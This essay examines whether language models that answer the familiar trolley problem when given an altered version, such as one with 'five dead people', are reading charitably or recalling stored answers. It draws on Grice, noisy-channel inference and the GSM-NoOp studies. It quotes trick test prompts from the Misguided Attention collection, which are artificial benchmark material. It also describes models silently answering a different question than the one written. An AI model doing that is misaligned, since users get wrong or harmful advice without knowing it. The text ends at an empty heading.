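# Do language models that answer the familiar version of an altered moral dilemma read it charitably?

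## Altered dilemmas and cooperative reading

An altered dilemma is a well-known moral dilemma with a detail changed in a way that changes the right answer. Large language models sometimes respond with the answer to the original dilemma. Some people take this as a sign that the models do not read carefully. Others reply that the models work out which question the user meant to ask and answer that one, as a considerate listener does after a slip of the tongue.

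The trolley problem is the standard example. In the familiar version, a runaway trolley with no brakes is heading for five people tied to the track, and an operator can send it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023, *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*). The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the problem, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it further in 1985 (EBSCO, *Trolley problem*). *Misguided Attention* (2024), a collection of prompts that a programmer known only as cpldcpu built to test language models, includes an altered version that begins, "Imagine a runaway trolley is hurtling down a track towards five dead people." The rest is nearly the same. You stand next to a lever, one living person is tied up on the other track, and you must say whether you would pull the lever.

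As written, the question is easy. Nobody on the first track can be saved, so pulling the lever would add one death and prevent none. Utilitarianism and deontology, which disagree about the familiar version, both favor leaving the lever alone here. Under utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total good it brings about, pulling the lever is worse because one more person dies. Under deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, the usual objection to killing applies, and no competing reason favors pulling the lever.

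In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called pulling the lever permissible in the ordinary lever case, with the highest confidence on a five-point scale, because it leads to "the death of one person rather than five". Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same verdict for much the same reason. These answers are reasonable for the ordinary case. But if GPT-5.5 gave its answer to the version in which the five people are already dead, its reason would be false, and following its advice would kill the only living person on either track.

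A more cautious reply can go wrong in the same way. In a student project, *ChatGPT Transcript*, the chatbot labelled the ordinary version "the classic trolley problem", said that it had no universally correct answer, and described a utilitarian and a deontological view. If the chatbot gave the same reply to the dead-people version, it would recommend nothing harmful, but it would present a question that has an answer as open. Both replies would count as substitution, which means answering the familiar version when asked the altered one, whatever the cause.

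### The Misguided Attention collection

cpldcpu started the collection in May 2024 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and other users have since contributed many of the prompts. They are, in the maker's description, "slight variations of commonly known thought experiments, riddles or paradoxes". In one, the cat in Schrödinger's famous thought experiment is already dead when it goes into the box, and the question is how likely it is to be alive a day later. In another, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage needs to get only the goat across the river, and every model tested gave the long solution to the original puzzle. The dead-people trolley is the one moral dilemma in the January 2025 version. Most of the other prompts have answers that logic or arithmetic can settle, so anyone who carries a finding from the collection over to moral questions is assuming that models handle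 the two alike.

The maker, cpldcpu, suggests that the original problems appear so often in training text that models mistake a variation for the original and give the original's solution without going through the details. cpldcpu compares this to the Einstellung effect in human psychology, where people who have practised a routine keep applying it to problems it no longer fits, and adds that one would have expected a computer to be free of the habit. This is a hypothesis, and the informal notes beside the prompts usually don't include how many times anyone tried them.

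Two of the observations are still useful. First, some answers alternate between contradictory lines of reasoning. That is odd for a reader who has settled on what the speaker meant, although one torn between two interpretations might do something similar. Second, contributors simplified a river-crossing prompt more than once to make it harder to misunderstand, until it described a man, a sheep and a boat that could carry both of them. Most models still gave messy solutions, some with several trips back and forth. It is hard to see what other question a charitable reader could have thought was intended.

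The failures have also changed over time. In the November 2024 version, cpldcpu noted that only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, had solved the dead-people trolley, but reported steady improvement across the collection, above all since OpenAI's o1 models began to reason at length before answering. More recent models can handle some altered trolleys. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a web page on which an AI company put a trolley problem with a broken lever to six models, all six voted not to pull it. That scenario states outright that no action can save anyone, which is much easier to notice than one adjective.

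A correct answer to a well-known prompt may also be weak evidence of careful reading. A researcher told IBM that two other viral trick questions had stopped working because people had discussed them on Reddit and the models had since learned them. The dead-people trolley problem has been public since 2024, so a current model that gets it right may have read the question carefully or already seen the answer.

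### Grice's cooperative principle

The philosopher Paul Grice developed the best-known theory of why a listener may properly look past a speaker's words. Grice (1975) observed in *Logic and Conversation* that the remarks in a conversation are rarely disconnected, and that the people in it usually share some purpose, even if a loose one. Each expects the other to make a contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by that purpose. He called this expectation the cooperative principle and placed four groups of more specific rules, the maxims, under it. He matched each group with an example of practical help to show that the maxims are part of reasonable behaviour in general.

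| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | Grice's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more | If I need four screws to mend a car, I expect you to hand me four |
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | If I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | While I am mixing ingredients, I do not expect a good book |
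| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | I expect you to show what you are contributing and to get on with it |

The maxims explain how people convey more than they say. Suppose a man standing beside his car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has said only that the garage is there. The driver presumes that she is cooperating, so he takes her remark to bear on his need for petrol. It would have no bearing if she believed that the garage was shut or had nothing to sell, so he concludes that she thinks it is, or at least may be, open with petrol in stock. She knows that he can work this out, and she says nothing to stop him. Grice's term for what she conveys in this way, beyond the literal meaning of her words, is "implicature".

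Implicatures can be withdrawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that the passer-by could add, without contradicting herself, that she does not know whether the garage is open. The entry also notes that people handle implicatures constantly, mostly without being aware of it. Grice did not require conscious reasoning, only that a hearer who grasps an implicature by intuition could replace the intuition with an argument. A language model's answer might likewise rest on an interpretation of what the speaker wanted, even if it contains no visible reasoning about the speaker.

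Grice's principle can support two readings of the dead-people trolley problem. Grice remarked that hearers who receive more information than they need may think the excess has some particular point. A reader who applies this to the extra word "dead" would take it seriously. But the question then becomes whether to kill a living person to keep a trolley off five corpses, which looks too easy for anyone to ask in earnest. A reader who expects the question to have a point could reasonably suspect a mistake.

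Correcting a mistake also differs from understanding an implicature, and the comparison with Grice tends to obscure this. The passer-by means her words and something further by them, whereas on the charitable reading of the trolley prompt, the writer did not mean "dead" at all. Grice lists several ways a speaker can fall short of a maxim, such as quietly violating it, openly flouting it, or having to choose between two that clash, and in all of these the speaker knows what words he is using. His principle gives a reader grounds to presume that the writer had a sensible purpose, but it does not settle when that presumption should override a word on the page. Defenders of charity need a further theory to settle that, namely noisy-channel inference, which weighs how likely a message was against how likely the error would be.

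Abbaschian (2026) writes in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that the expectations that let people understand each other also produce misunderstandings when speaker and listener start from different background assumptions. The review also describes the linguist Rachel Giora's graded salience hypothesis, which holds that people give priority to the meanings most familiar to them. A listener can thus reach the wrong meaning without reasoning carelessly. Showing that familiarity influenced a model's answer is therefore not enough to show that the model failed to interpret the question, since familiarity also influences ordinary human interpretation.

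### How a chat model is made

A developer first trains a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The network learns, for example, what usually follows the opening of a trolley problem. The developer then trains it on requests paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning, so that it answers questions when it might otherwise have continued the text with more questions. In preference training, human or automated raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Recent models also go through a stage that rewards correct answers reached after written working, called a reasoning trace, often on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. Substitution could arise from more than one of these stages. Training on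 prediction favours the usual continuation, raters may prefer replies that guess what a badly worded question meant, and a reasoning trace gives the model an opportunity to take account of the odd word or to dismiss it.

### Explaining an answer and excusing it

There are three main positions on whether substitution is an interpretation of the question and, if so, whether it is a good one. The charitable-reading defence is that substitution is a reasonable inference about what the speaker meant. The relevance objection to this is that a cooperative reader would assume the speaker included the changed detail for a reason. The recall account is that the familiar wording triggers a stored answer and no interpretation takes place.

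Work on puzzles supports the recall account. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, begin with a riddle that any schoolchild could solve but that a model answered confidently and wrongly. They contrast the model's wide recall with its poor grasp of what the question says. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models tend to fail trivial versions of famous puzzles even when they can solve differently worded problems that need the same logic. This second result is evidence against the view that models simply lack the reasoning ability. It is weaker evidence against charitable reading, because a differently worded problem has no famous original that a reader might suppose the writer meant.

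The charitable-reading defence combines two claims that people on both sides tend to conflate. The first is that charity explains the answer, meaning that the model took account of what the speaker probably wanted when it produced the answer. The second is that charity excuses the answer, meaning that replying to the familiar version was an acceptable response to the question as written. The recall account contradicts the first claim. The relevance objection applies mostly to the second, and someone who raises it can accept that the model interpreted the question but argue that it did so badly.

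Whether a model read an altered dilemma charitably is a separate question from whether its answer was acceptable. A teacher who wants the standard discussion of the trolley problem for a class might type the problem from memory and include the word "dead" by mistake. A model that merely recalls the standard discussion gives her what she needs, even though charity played no part in its answer. A student might instead choose the word "dead" on purpose, and a model might consider what he meant, decide that he had made a mistake, and answer the familiar version without telling him. Charity explains that answer but may not excuse it, because the model could have briefly mentioned its guess and let him correct it.

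The two claims also need different evidence. To find out whether charity explains substitution, researchers have to examine how models produce their answers, including whether they register the change and whether their answers shift when the context makes a slip more or less likely. Whether charity excuses substitution depends much less on the models' inner workings than on how often people who send such a question mean the familiar one, and how a wrong guess would affect them. For example, a wrong guess about a man, a sheep and a boat wastes a minute of reading, but acting on a wrong guess about the lever would kill someone.

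## The case that models are reading the question charitably

People who defend substitution often begin by pointing to typing errors. In one online discussion, users compared replies to an altered version of a riddle about a surgeon. In the familiar version, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon, who is the boy's mother, refuses to operate on him because "he's my son". The altered version put a man and his cousin in the car, but ChatGPT still explained that the surgeon was the boy's mother and that the riddle plays on a stereotype. One user saw nothing wrong with this, because ChatGPT regularly answered the question they meant despite their typos, and the surgeon answer seemed to be the same useful behavior.

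Spelled out, the defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people who type a near-copy of a famous dilemma mean the famous one.
2. A reader who sees a probable slip is right to answer the question that the writer meant.
3. Language models already do this with typos, and nobody objects.
4. Answering the familiar version of an altered dilemma is the same act, applied to a whole word or fact.
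5. So substitution is a reasonable inference about what the writer meant.

We would need to count real prompts to establish that most people mean the familiar version. The claim is plausible for the general public, since students and teachers who want the ordinary trolley problem probably far outnumber people who write trick versions of it. But it is false of a test set like the Misguided Attention collection, where every change is deliberate. The rule about answering the intended question has good support from research on human readers, and the premise about typos is roughly true. Most of the disagreement is over whether answering the familiar version instead of the altered one is the same act as fixing a typo.

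### Noisy-channel inference

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have a precise account of when a reader should look past the words on the page. They borrowed it from Claude Shannon's theory of sending messages over unreliable lines, and they call it noisy-channel inference. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, set out the central formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

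P(intended | written) ∝ P(intended) × P(written | intended)

The left-hand side is the probability that the writer intended a particular message, given the words the reader received. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so a reader can calculate the right-hand side for each candidate message and compare the results. P(intended), the prior, is the probability that someone would send that message, judged before seeing the wording. P(written | intended), the likelihood, is the probability that a writer who intended that message would produce exactly these words, including any slips.

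Ryskin and colleagues refer to the sentence a person perceives, because people mishear and misread as well as misspeak. A language model receives the exact characters the user sent, so if it is correcting a slip, the slip must be the user's.

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether people read implausible sentences charitably. Participants read grammatical but absurd sentences, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and then answered a question such as whether the daughter had received something. The literal answer is no, because the mother gave the daughter to the candle. Many participants answered yes, as if the writer had left out "to" before "the daughter".

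How often they did this depended on how big a slip they had to assume. According to MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life*, participants kept to the literal meaning about 50% of the time when one edit would have made the sentence sensible, and about 97% of the time when it would have taken two. They also assumed a missing word more readily than an extra one. The formula explains why. A writer who drops a word can only drop one of the few that belong in the sentence, but a writer who adds one by accident could have added almost any word in the language, so any particular addition is improbable. (The "dead" in the dead-people trolley problem is an addition, which makes it harder to put down to a slip.)

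Participants also repaired more sentences when the surrounding text contained more errors, and fewer when absurd sentences became common, since someone who keeps writing absurd things probably means them. Ryskin and colleagues replicated the effect of errors with 40 healthy adults, some of whom also read sentences containing slips like "in the time of nick".

These experiments support the premise that good readers correct slips, but they also limit it. Anyone who cites people's charitable reading in defence of a model has to show that people would take the change in the dilemma for a slip.

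### A one-letter slip

The defence is strongest when the change is tiny. In another well-known version of the trolley problem, you stand on a bridge above the track, and the only way to save the five people is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Many people who would pull the lever refuse to push him. Suppose a user writes "a large van" instead of "a large man". If the user means it and nobody is in the van, the question is easy, and the answer is to push the van. If "van" is a typo, the user is still asking the hard question about the man.

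All the numbers in this example are invented. Say that 95% of people who send a prompt this close to the familiar version want the familiar version, and 5% want a version with some object in the man's place. Someone who means "man" types "van" once in 1,000 times. Someone who wants an object could have chosen a boulder or a piano, or described the scene differently, so say that this writer arrives at exactly this wording once in 100 times. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives:

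- familiar version: 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095
- altered version: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

The odds are 1.9 to 1 that the writer meant the familiar version, a probability of about 66%. A reader who assumed "van" was a slip would be right about two times in three. This is because, although a writer who means "van" is ten times as likely to write it as one who doesn't, far more people want the familiar version.

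The result depends heavily on the prior. Here is the same calculation with the two likelihoods unchanged and three different guesses about who is writing:

| Share of writers who mean the familiar version | Odds for the familiar version | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 95% | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |

With these likelihoods, the familiar version is the better guess only if more than about 91% of such writers intend it. That may well be true of the public, but it would not be true on a website where people swap trick questions. A model that guesses well for ordinary users could therefore still guess badly for the people who test it.

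The formula also shows where the comparison with typos is weak. A reader can correct "trolely" with near certainty because nobody means to write it, but "van" is a real word that makes a real question. If there is a 66% chance that the writer meant the familiar version, a model that makes a silent correction, answering that version without saying that it differs from the question written, gives the wrong answer to about one writer in three. That writer may not realise it. The typo analogy therefore does not show that silent correction is acceptable for "van", even though it is for "trolely".

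### Whether models repair what they read

Models do look past typos, though less reliably than their users may think. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a test on questions that each model had answered correctly without typos. The researchers then put typos into between one and 16 tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes. Accuracy fell, though less for larger models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a test with typos that imitated the slips people make on the keyboard layouts of different languages. Small and large models alike did noticeably worse, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help.

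Both teams count it as a fault when a model misreads a question because of a typo, which supports the defence in one respect. A developer who wants good scores on such tests has to encourage models to answer the question the user probably meant, and a set of altered dilemmas may then penalise them for doing so.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that a chat model could revise what a sentence says, which goes well beyond fixing its spelling. They gave sentences like the one about the candle to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a smaller open model, presenting each item 1,000 times. ChatGPT was more likely to make the daughter the recipient when the sentence seemed to be missing a "to" than when it seemed to have an extra one, as in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". People show the same asymmetry. A preference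 for sensible meanings alone would not obviously produce it, because the two sentences are equally absurd. Vicuna did not show the pattern, so it doesn't come automatically with learning to predict text.

In another experiment, closer to an altered dilemma, Cai and colleagues asked the models questions that contained a false detail, such as which comic strip features Snoopy, the black and white cat (Snoopy is a dog). ChatGPT caught fewer of these errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one, like "cat", than when it was more distant, like "mouse". A charitable reader might let the closer word pass because it is more likely to be a slip, but a model that failed to notice the error would behave the same way.

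A more recent experiment has the same ambiguity. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked yes-or-no questions about who had done what. In some trials they put arithmetic problems between the words, which the model either had to solve or could ignore. Three of the models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, leaned further towards the sensible reading when they had to do the arithmetic, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. The other four did about as badly whether they had to solve the arithmetic or could ignore it.

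Emura and Sugawara call this shift rational inference, meaning the kind of repair that Gibson's team found in people. Their analysis of the errors suggests something cruder. The three models often went wrong where the main words alone, taken in order, suggest a sensible event. For example, a hurried reader who picks out only "chef", "sent", "friend" and "gift" from "The chef sent the friend to the gift" could guess that the chef sent the friend a gift. One could still call this rational, because a busy reader should trust its own grasp of the sentence less. But that would mean correcting for the reader's own mistakes, while the charitable-reading defence depends on the writer having made the error. Emura and Sugawara note that shallow processing could also explain such behaviour, and they leave the mechanism open.

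### Who has made the defence, and how firmly

Much of the support for the defence comes from passing remarks online. Many concern a question that went viral in 2026: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is very close, should you walk or drive? Models often answered "walk", which leaves the car at home. IBM reports that one camp on social media took this as proof that the models were not so intelligent, while the other blamed the prompt's writers for leaving out information.

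Some commenters went further and argued that the model had assumed the question was genuine. Nobody who needed to take a dirty car to the car wash would ask whether to walk there, so a trusting reader looks for a situation in which the question makes sense, such as the car already being there. One commenter reported that GPT-5.2 recommended walking when asked directly and driving when the same question was labelled a brainteaser. We would expect this if the model had taken the unlabelled question as sincere, but it is a single anecdote, and the label may only have prompted the model to work more carefully.

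The models' own explanations fit this account poorly. IBM quotes a model that recommended walking because starting the car, pulling out and finding a parking spot would take longer. If the user has only one car, it can't already be at the car wash in that answer. The car-wash question also has no famous original, so even a successful defence of the answer would apply only partly to altered dilemmas.

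IBM's own view is milder than the charitable-reading defence. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, said that such challenges test whether a model can tell what a user wants, and the article adds that failure is unsurprising when the question is deliberately unclear. On this view, the model is excused because it could not know what the user meant, whereas on the charitable-reading defence it worked that out.

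In 2025 a blogger looked into why ChatGPT often said yes when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. One of the blogger's theories was that ChatGPT was being charitable and assumed that the user knew there were no mammoths last December, so must have meant some December long ago. If so, ChatGPT should have treated other extinct animals the same way, but it correctly said no when asked about Steller's sea cows, steppe bison and Neanderthals.

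The blogger tentatively concluded that the cause was popularity. News stories had emphasized the discovery that mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, for thousands of years longer than scientists had believed, so text about mammoths being "still alive" was common. When the blogger asked about mainland mammoths, ChatGPT went back to answering no. A defender could reply that the news also made people more likely to ask about late-surviving mammoths, which would raise the prior for that reading. But one of ChatGPT's longer replies said that mammoths had lived in regions where December was part of their natural environment, and probably no one would have been asking about that.

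### Sarkar's objection and his own proposal

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, rejects a defence similar to the charitable-reading one. He calls it the "alternative context defence", meaning any explanation that supplies a plausible setting in which the wrong-looking answer would be right. When a chatbot says that 9.11 is higher than 9.9, for example, a defender can point out that this is true of software versions, or of dates if 9.11 stands for 11 September. The charitable reading of an altered dilemma differs in that it changes the user's words rather than the setting.

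Sarkar objects that such explanations are brittle. If a chatbot had mistaken 9.11 for a software version, telling it that the numbers are ordinary decimals should correct its answer, and a rewording that adds no context should make no difference. Sarkar observes that extra context may fail to fix a silly answer, while a slight rewording often works. Similarly, a reader of an altered dilemma who has decided that "van" is a typo should keep that reading when the user rephrases an unrelated part of the prompt, and drop it when the user says that the van is real.

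This is a good objection to the claim that charity explains the answers. It is weaker against the claim that charity excuses them, since an answer can suit the user however the model arrived at it. Another of Sarkar's complaints is more relevant to that second claim: "In absolving the model, these defences incriminate the user." Calling substitution charitable implies that the user made a mistake, which will irritate anyone who changed the dilemma on purpose.

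Sarkar offers a different defence, that silly answers to viral questions are correct because the people who ask want them. Someone who asks a chatbot how many rocks to eat each day already knows the answer and hopes for something absurd to share. Once a question has become famous for silly answers, he thinks, we can assume that whoever types it is joining in the joke.

Both defences appeal to what the user wanted, but they disagree about what that was. On the charitable reading, someone who sends the dead-people trolley problem wants a sensible answer to the ordinary one, whereas Sarkar thinks a person sending it as a well-known trick wants a foolish answer to the question as written. He may be right about many of the people who post such exchanges online. But his argument is about what the answers are worth to people, and it doesn't require the model to have recognised a joke. He also limits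 it to answers whose absurdity is obvious to everyone in on the joke, and accepts that subtler ones might mislead people who sincerely want to know. A fluent, confident discussion of whether to pull the lever is not obviously absurd, because a reader has to go back to the prompt and find the word "dead" to see what is wrong with it.

### What the defence predicts

If models answer the familiar version because they infer a slip, they should do so more often when a slip is more likely. They should do it more for "a large van" than for "a parked delivery van with nobody inside", which no one types by accident. But small changes are also easier to overlook, so the recall account predicts the same difference. A better test would keep the altered words the same and add typos to the rest of the prompt. Human readers assume more slips in text that is full of errors, and a charitable model should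 too. On the recall account, the added typos should not increase substitution, and might reduce it by making the wording less familiar.

Substitution should also become rarer when the prompt rules out a mistake. The user could add that "van" is not a typo, which makes a slip very unlikely, or announce that several altered dilemmas will follow, which makes a deliberate change more likely. But these notes also draw attention to the change, which would help a model that had merely missed it. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the model copy out the question before answering, which makes the word hard to miss without indicating whether the user meant it. A model that had inferred a slip should still answer the familiar version, while one that had overlooked the word should often stop doing so.

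Finally, a charitable reading should leave some sign that the model detected the change, because choosing between two versions of a question requires processing both. The model might mention the odd word in its reply or identify it as a probable typo in its reasoning trace. The lack of any such sign would be only weak evidence against a charitable reading. Roger Levy, a linguist who has studied the same problem, told MIT News that people correct errors all the time and mostly do not notice. A charitable reading would be much harder to defend if the model were asked what was standing on the bridge, with the prompt available in the conversation, and still answered that it was a man.

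## The case that a cooperative reader would answer the altered question

The relevance objection starts from the word "dead" in "five dead people", which the familiar trolley problem does not contain. Cooperative speakers don't add irrelevant details, so a reader who trusts the writer should assume that "dead" matters to the question. The right answer is then to leave the lever alone. On this view, a model that discusses whether to sacrifice one person for five is not reading charitably, because its answer assumes the writer added a word for no reason.

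The objection relies on the same maxims as the defence, especially Quantity and Relation. Whether the five people are alive is plainly relevant, since the only reason to pull the lever is to save them. If the prompt had said instead that the five people were tall, a reader could have ignored that detail without getting anything wrong.

People ask easy questions for good reasons, which counts against the defence that the altered question is too easy for anyone to ask in earnest. A teacher asks her class things she already knows, and a pupil cooperates by answering the question she asked, even if she could have asked a harder one. Someone who sends an altered dilemma to a chatbot may want to test it or amuse a friend. Either purpose explains the word "dead", so the reader can make sense of the question without assuming a mistake.

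### How listeners treat unexpected and needless details

Listeners sometimes make sense of a seemingly unnecessary remark by inferring something the speaker didn't say. Suppose a friend tells you that Mary went to a restaurant and adds that she paid. People normally pay at restaurants, so you may conclude that Mary often leaves without paying. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) found that needless remarks can trigger such inferences. Not everyone draws them, and *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) describes variation both between people and between the events mentioned.

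Speakers also add words that listeners don't need, so the premise about idle detail is too strong. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) models speakers who describe objects more fully than necessary, and leaves open whether they do so to help the listener or because of how people produce speech. But a needless word usually repeats something the listener could see or guess, like "yellow" in "yellow banana", whereas "dead" contradicts what a reader of a trolley problem would otherwise assume. The objection therefore needs only the weaker premise that people rarely add a detail that changes the answer unless they mean it.

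In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared expected and unexpected details, with about 900 participants in all. In the first experiment, 330 people rated how likely various events were to follow others. For example, someone who thanks their boss probably means it and probably isn't in tears. The researchers kept 858 sets in which most raters agreed that one follow-up was likely and the other unlikely.

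In the second experiment, 575 people read short dialogues built from 450 of those sets. One character tells another that their friend Anahita thanked her boss. Some participants read only that, while others also read either "She meant it" or "She was in tears", sometimes introduced by "And hey, guess what". Everyone then rated how likely Anahita was, in general, to mean it or to be in tears when she thanked her boss.

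Participants took the surprising detail, that Anahita was in tears, as a fact about her. Those who read it rated tears as more likely for her than those who had not, whether or not "And hey, guess what" came first. The expected detail, "She meant it," on its own made people think that Anahita usually means it. They tended to infer that she usually doesn't only when the detail followed "And hey, guess what." That inference was stronger when it put the person in a bad light.

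The result for plain mentions conflicts with the 2022 study, in which a needless remark could trigger the inference without any such introduction. Chi and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's longer backstories, which discussed what was typical, may have primed its readers. The two studies agree more closely about emphasis. *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* reports that stress, an exclamation mark or an opening "Oh yeah" strengthened the inference in earlier work.

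The relevance objection doesn't depend on the disputed result, because "dead" is an unexpected detail, not a needless one. The new study supports the objection with evidence that readers believe unexpected details by default, even when nothing draws attention to them. That evidence is limited, because a woman in tears is unusual but makes sense, whereas a dilemma about saving corpses looks odd as a dilemma. The absurd sentences about the mother, the daughter and the candle are more like the dilemma in that respect, and many readers did correct those when one missing word would explain them. Ratings also don't show everything readers were thinking. *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances* points out that the earlier studies never asked participants what they had inferred.

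### The calculation for an added word

We can use the noisy-channel formula to put the objection in numbers, which are again invented. As with the van, the prior is 95% to 5% in favor of the familiar version, and someone who wants an altered version produces exactly this wording once in 100 times. Someone who means five living people would have to accidentally add a whole word that fits the grammar and removes the dilemma. We assume this happens once in 100,000 times.

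- familiar version: 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000095
- altered version: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

The odds are about 53 to 1 that the writer meant "dead", so the familiar version has a probability of about 2%, compared with 66% in the "van" case. The two calculations differ only in how easily the slip happens.

A defender can dispute the prior. With these likelihoods, the familiar version becomes the better guess once more than 99.9% of such writers want it, which is possible for a chatbot with very many users. If only one writer in 2,000 wanted an altered version, the probability that the writer wanted the familiar one would rise to about 67%. But the defence would then depend on almost nobody altering the trolley problem on purpose, and altered versions have circulated online for years.

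### Which alterations look like slips

The same method can compare different kinds of alteration. The table changes only the chance of the slip, and those chances are invented too.

| Alteration | Example | Chance of the slip | Probability that the writer meant the familiar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter changed | "a large van" for "a large man" | 1 in 1,000 | 66% |
| A word left out | The five people "are able to get off the track", without "not" | 1 in 2,000 | 49% |
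| Two details swapped | One person is ahead of the trolley and five are on the side track | 1 in 5,000 | 28% |
| A word added | "five dead people" | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |

Gibson's team found that readers assume a missing word more readily than an extra one, which supports ranking the omission above the addition. But the sentences they tested were not dilemmas, and the positions of the other two rows are guesses. For instance, someone retelling the problem from memory might easily put the people on the wrong tracks, so the swap may belong higher in the table.

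Neither reading of the omission or the swap is safe enough to adopt without comment. If the writer meant to put one person ahead of the trolley and five on the side track, following the familiar advice to pull the lever would kill five people to save one.

### GSM-NoOp and the opposite excuse

People have also used Grice to defend models that took a detail too seriously. The best-known case is GSM-NoOp, a test from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) that adds a remark to grade-school math word problems that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

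Every model did worse on these problems, and one small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR, 2024) criticizes much of the original paper's statistics but confirmed that the decline was significant for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data without understanding the problems. Perhaps the models had seen many similar problems in which the right step was to subtract.

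*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post from the same month, offered a more charitable explanation. If an acquaintance asked this question in conversation, the blogger would assume the size of the five kiwis mattered, perhaps because only kiwis of a certain size count. The blogger then gave ChatGPT the problem with a warning that test questions may contain irrelevant information meant to mislead, and it answered 190. This was a single trial, and the warning nearly told the model what the trap was.

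In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that some apparent weaknesses of models in mathematics may reflect sensitivity to what writers communicate. Their examples include reactions to extraneous information. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o wrote word problems from equations and then tried to recover the equations. It recovered the original 52% of the time and the same equation written in reverse only 0.2% of the time. The model evidently retained some information about how the writer had arranged the equation, but the experiment did not test irrelevant remarks.

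*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the excuse more directly, on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems, so the researchers had a model write new remarks for 945 problems. Scores fell again. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check which remarks were irrelevant, and it classified only 117 that way. It rejected, for example, a remark that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which a sensible person might well take into account. On the 117 approved problems, the models lost between zero and two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

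This is decent evidence that the models had been responding to remarks that might have mattered. Even the 2024 version of GPT-4o recovered, so progress since then can't be the whole explanation. However, a language model chose the problems and may have kept the ones that language models find easy. Claude Opus, the second auditor, kept 36% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the loss on its selection was also indistinguishable from zero.

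GSM-NoOp is therefore a poor guide to what leading models do now, though older open models still have the problem. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built their own version and found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 95% to 78%. It fell only about five points when the same numbers appeared in a harmless description, so the content of the remark made much of the difference. They traced the failure to the stage at which the model selects which operations to perform. A reader could go wrong at that stage either by thinking the small kiwis mattered or by subtracting out of habit.

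An older result is harder to reconcile with the Gricean excuse. Mirzadeh's team gave two small models eight worked examples, each with an irrelevant remark in the question that the solution left out. One model did no better than before, and the other did slightly worse. A person who had seen eight such examples would surely stop assuming that every remark mattered.

### Whether both excuses can be right

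The argument for the kiwi answer is that speakers mention only what matters, so the model was right to use the remark. But people who defend the answer to the dead-people trolley problem say the model was right to disregard something the speaker mentioned. Different people have made these two arguments, so they need not have contradicted themselves. But anyone who defends models in general as cooperative readers needs a rule for when to trust an odd detail, because without one they could call almost any wrong answer charitable after the fact.

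Under noisy-channel inference, a reader should take a detail seriously unless it is more likely to be a slip. The answer of 185 is therefore excusable, since nobody types a clause about undersized kiwis by accident. Reading "van" as "man" can be excusable too. Ignoring "dead" is excusable only if deliberate alterations are so rare that a slip is more likely.

A defender can fairly point out that the kiwi problem, unlike the trolley problem, has no famous original that a reader who suspects a slip could answer instead. This is why the prior should favor the familiar trolley problem, and the calculation's 95% starting point already reflects this.

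### Careless writers, faulty memories and garbled copies

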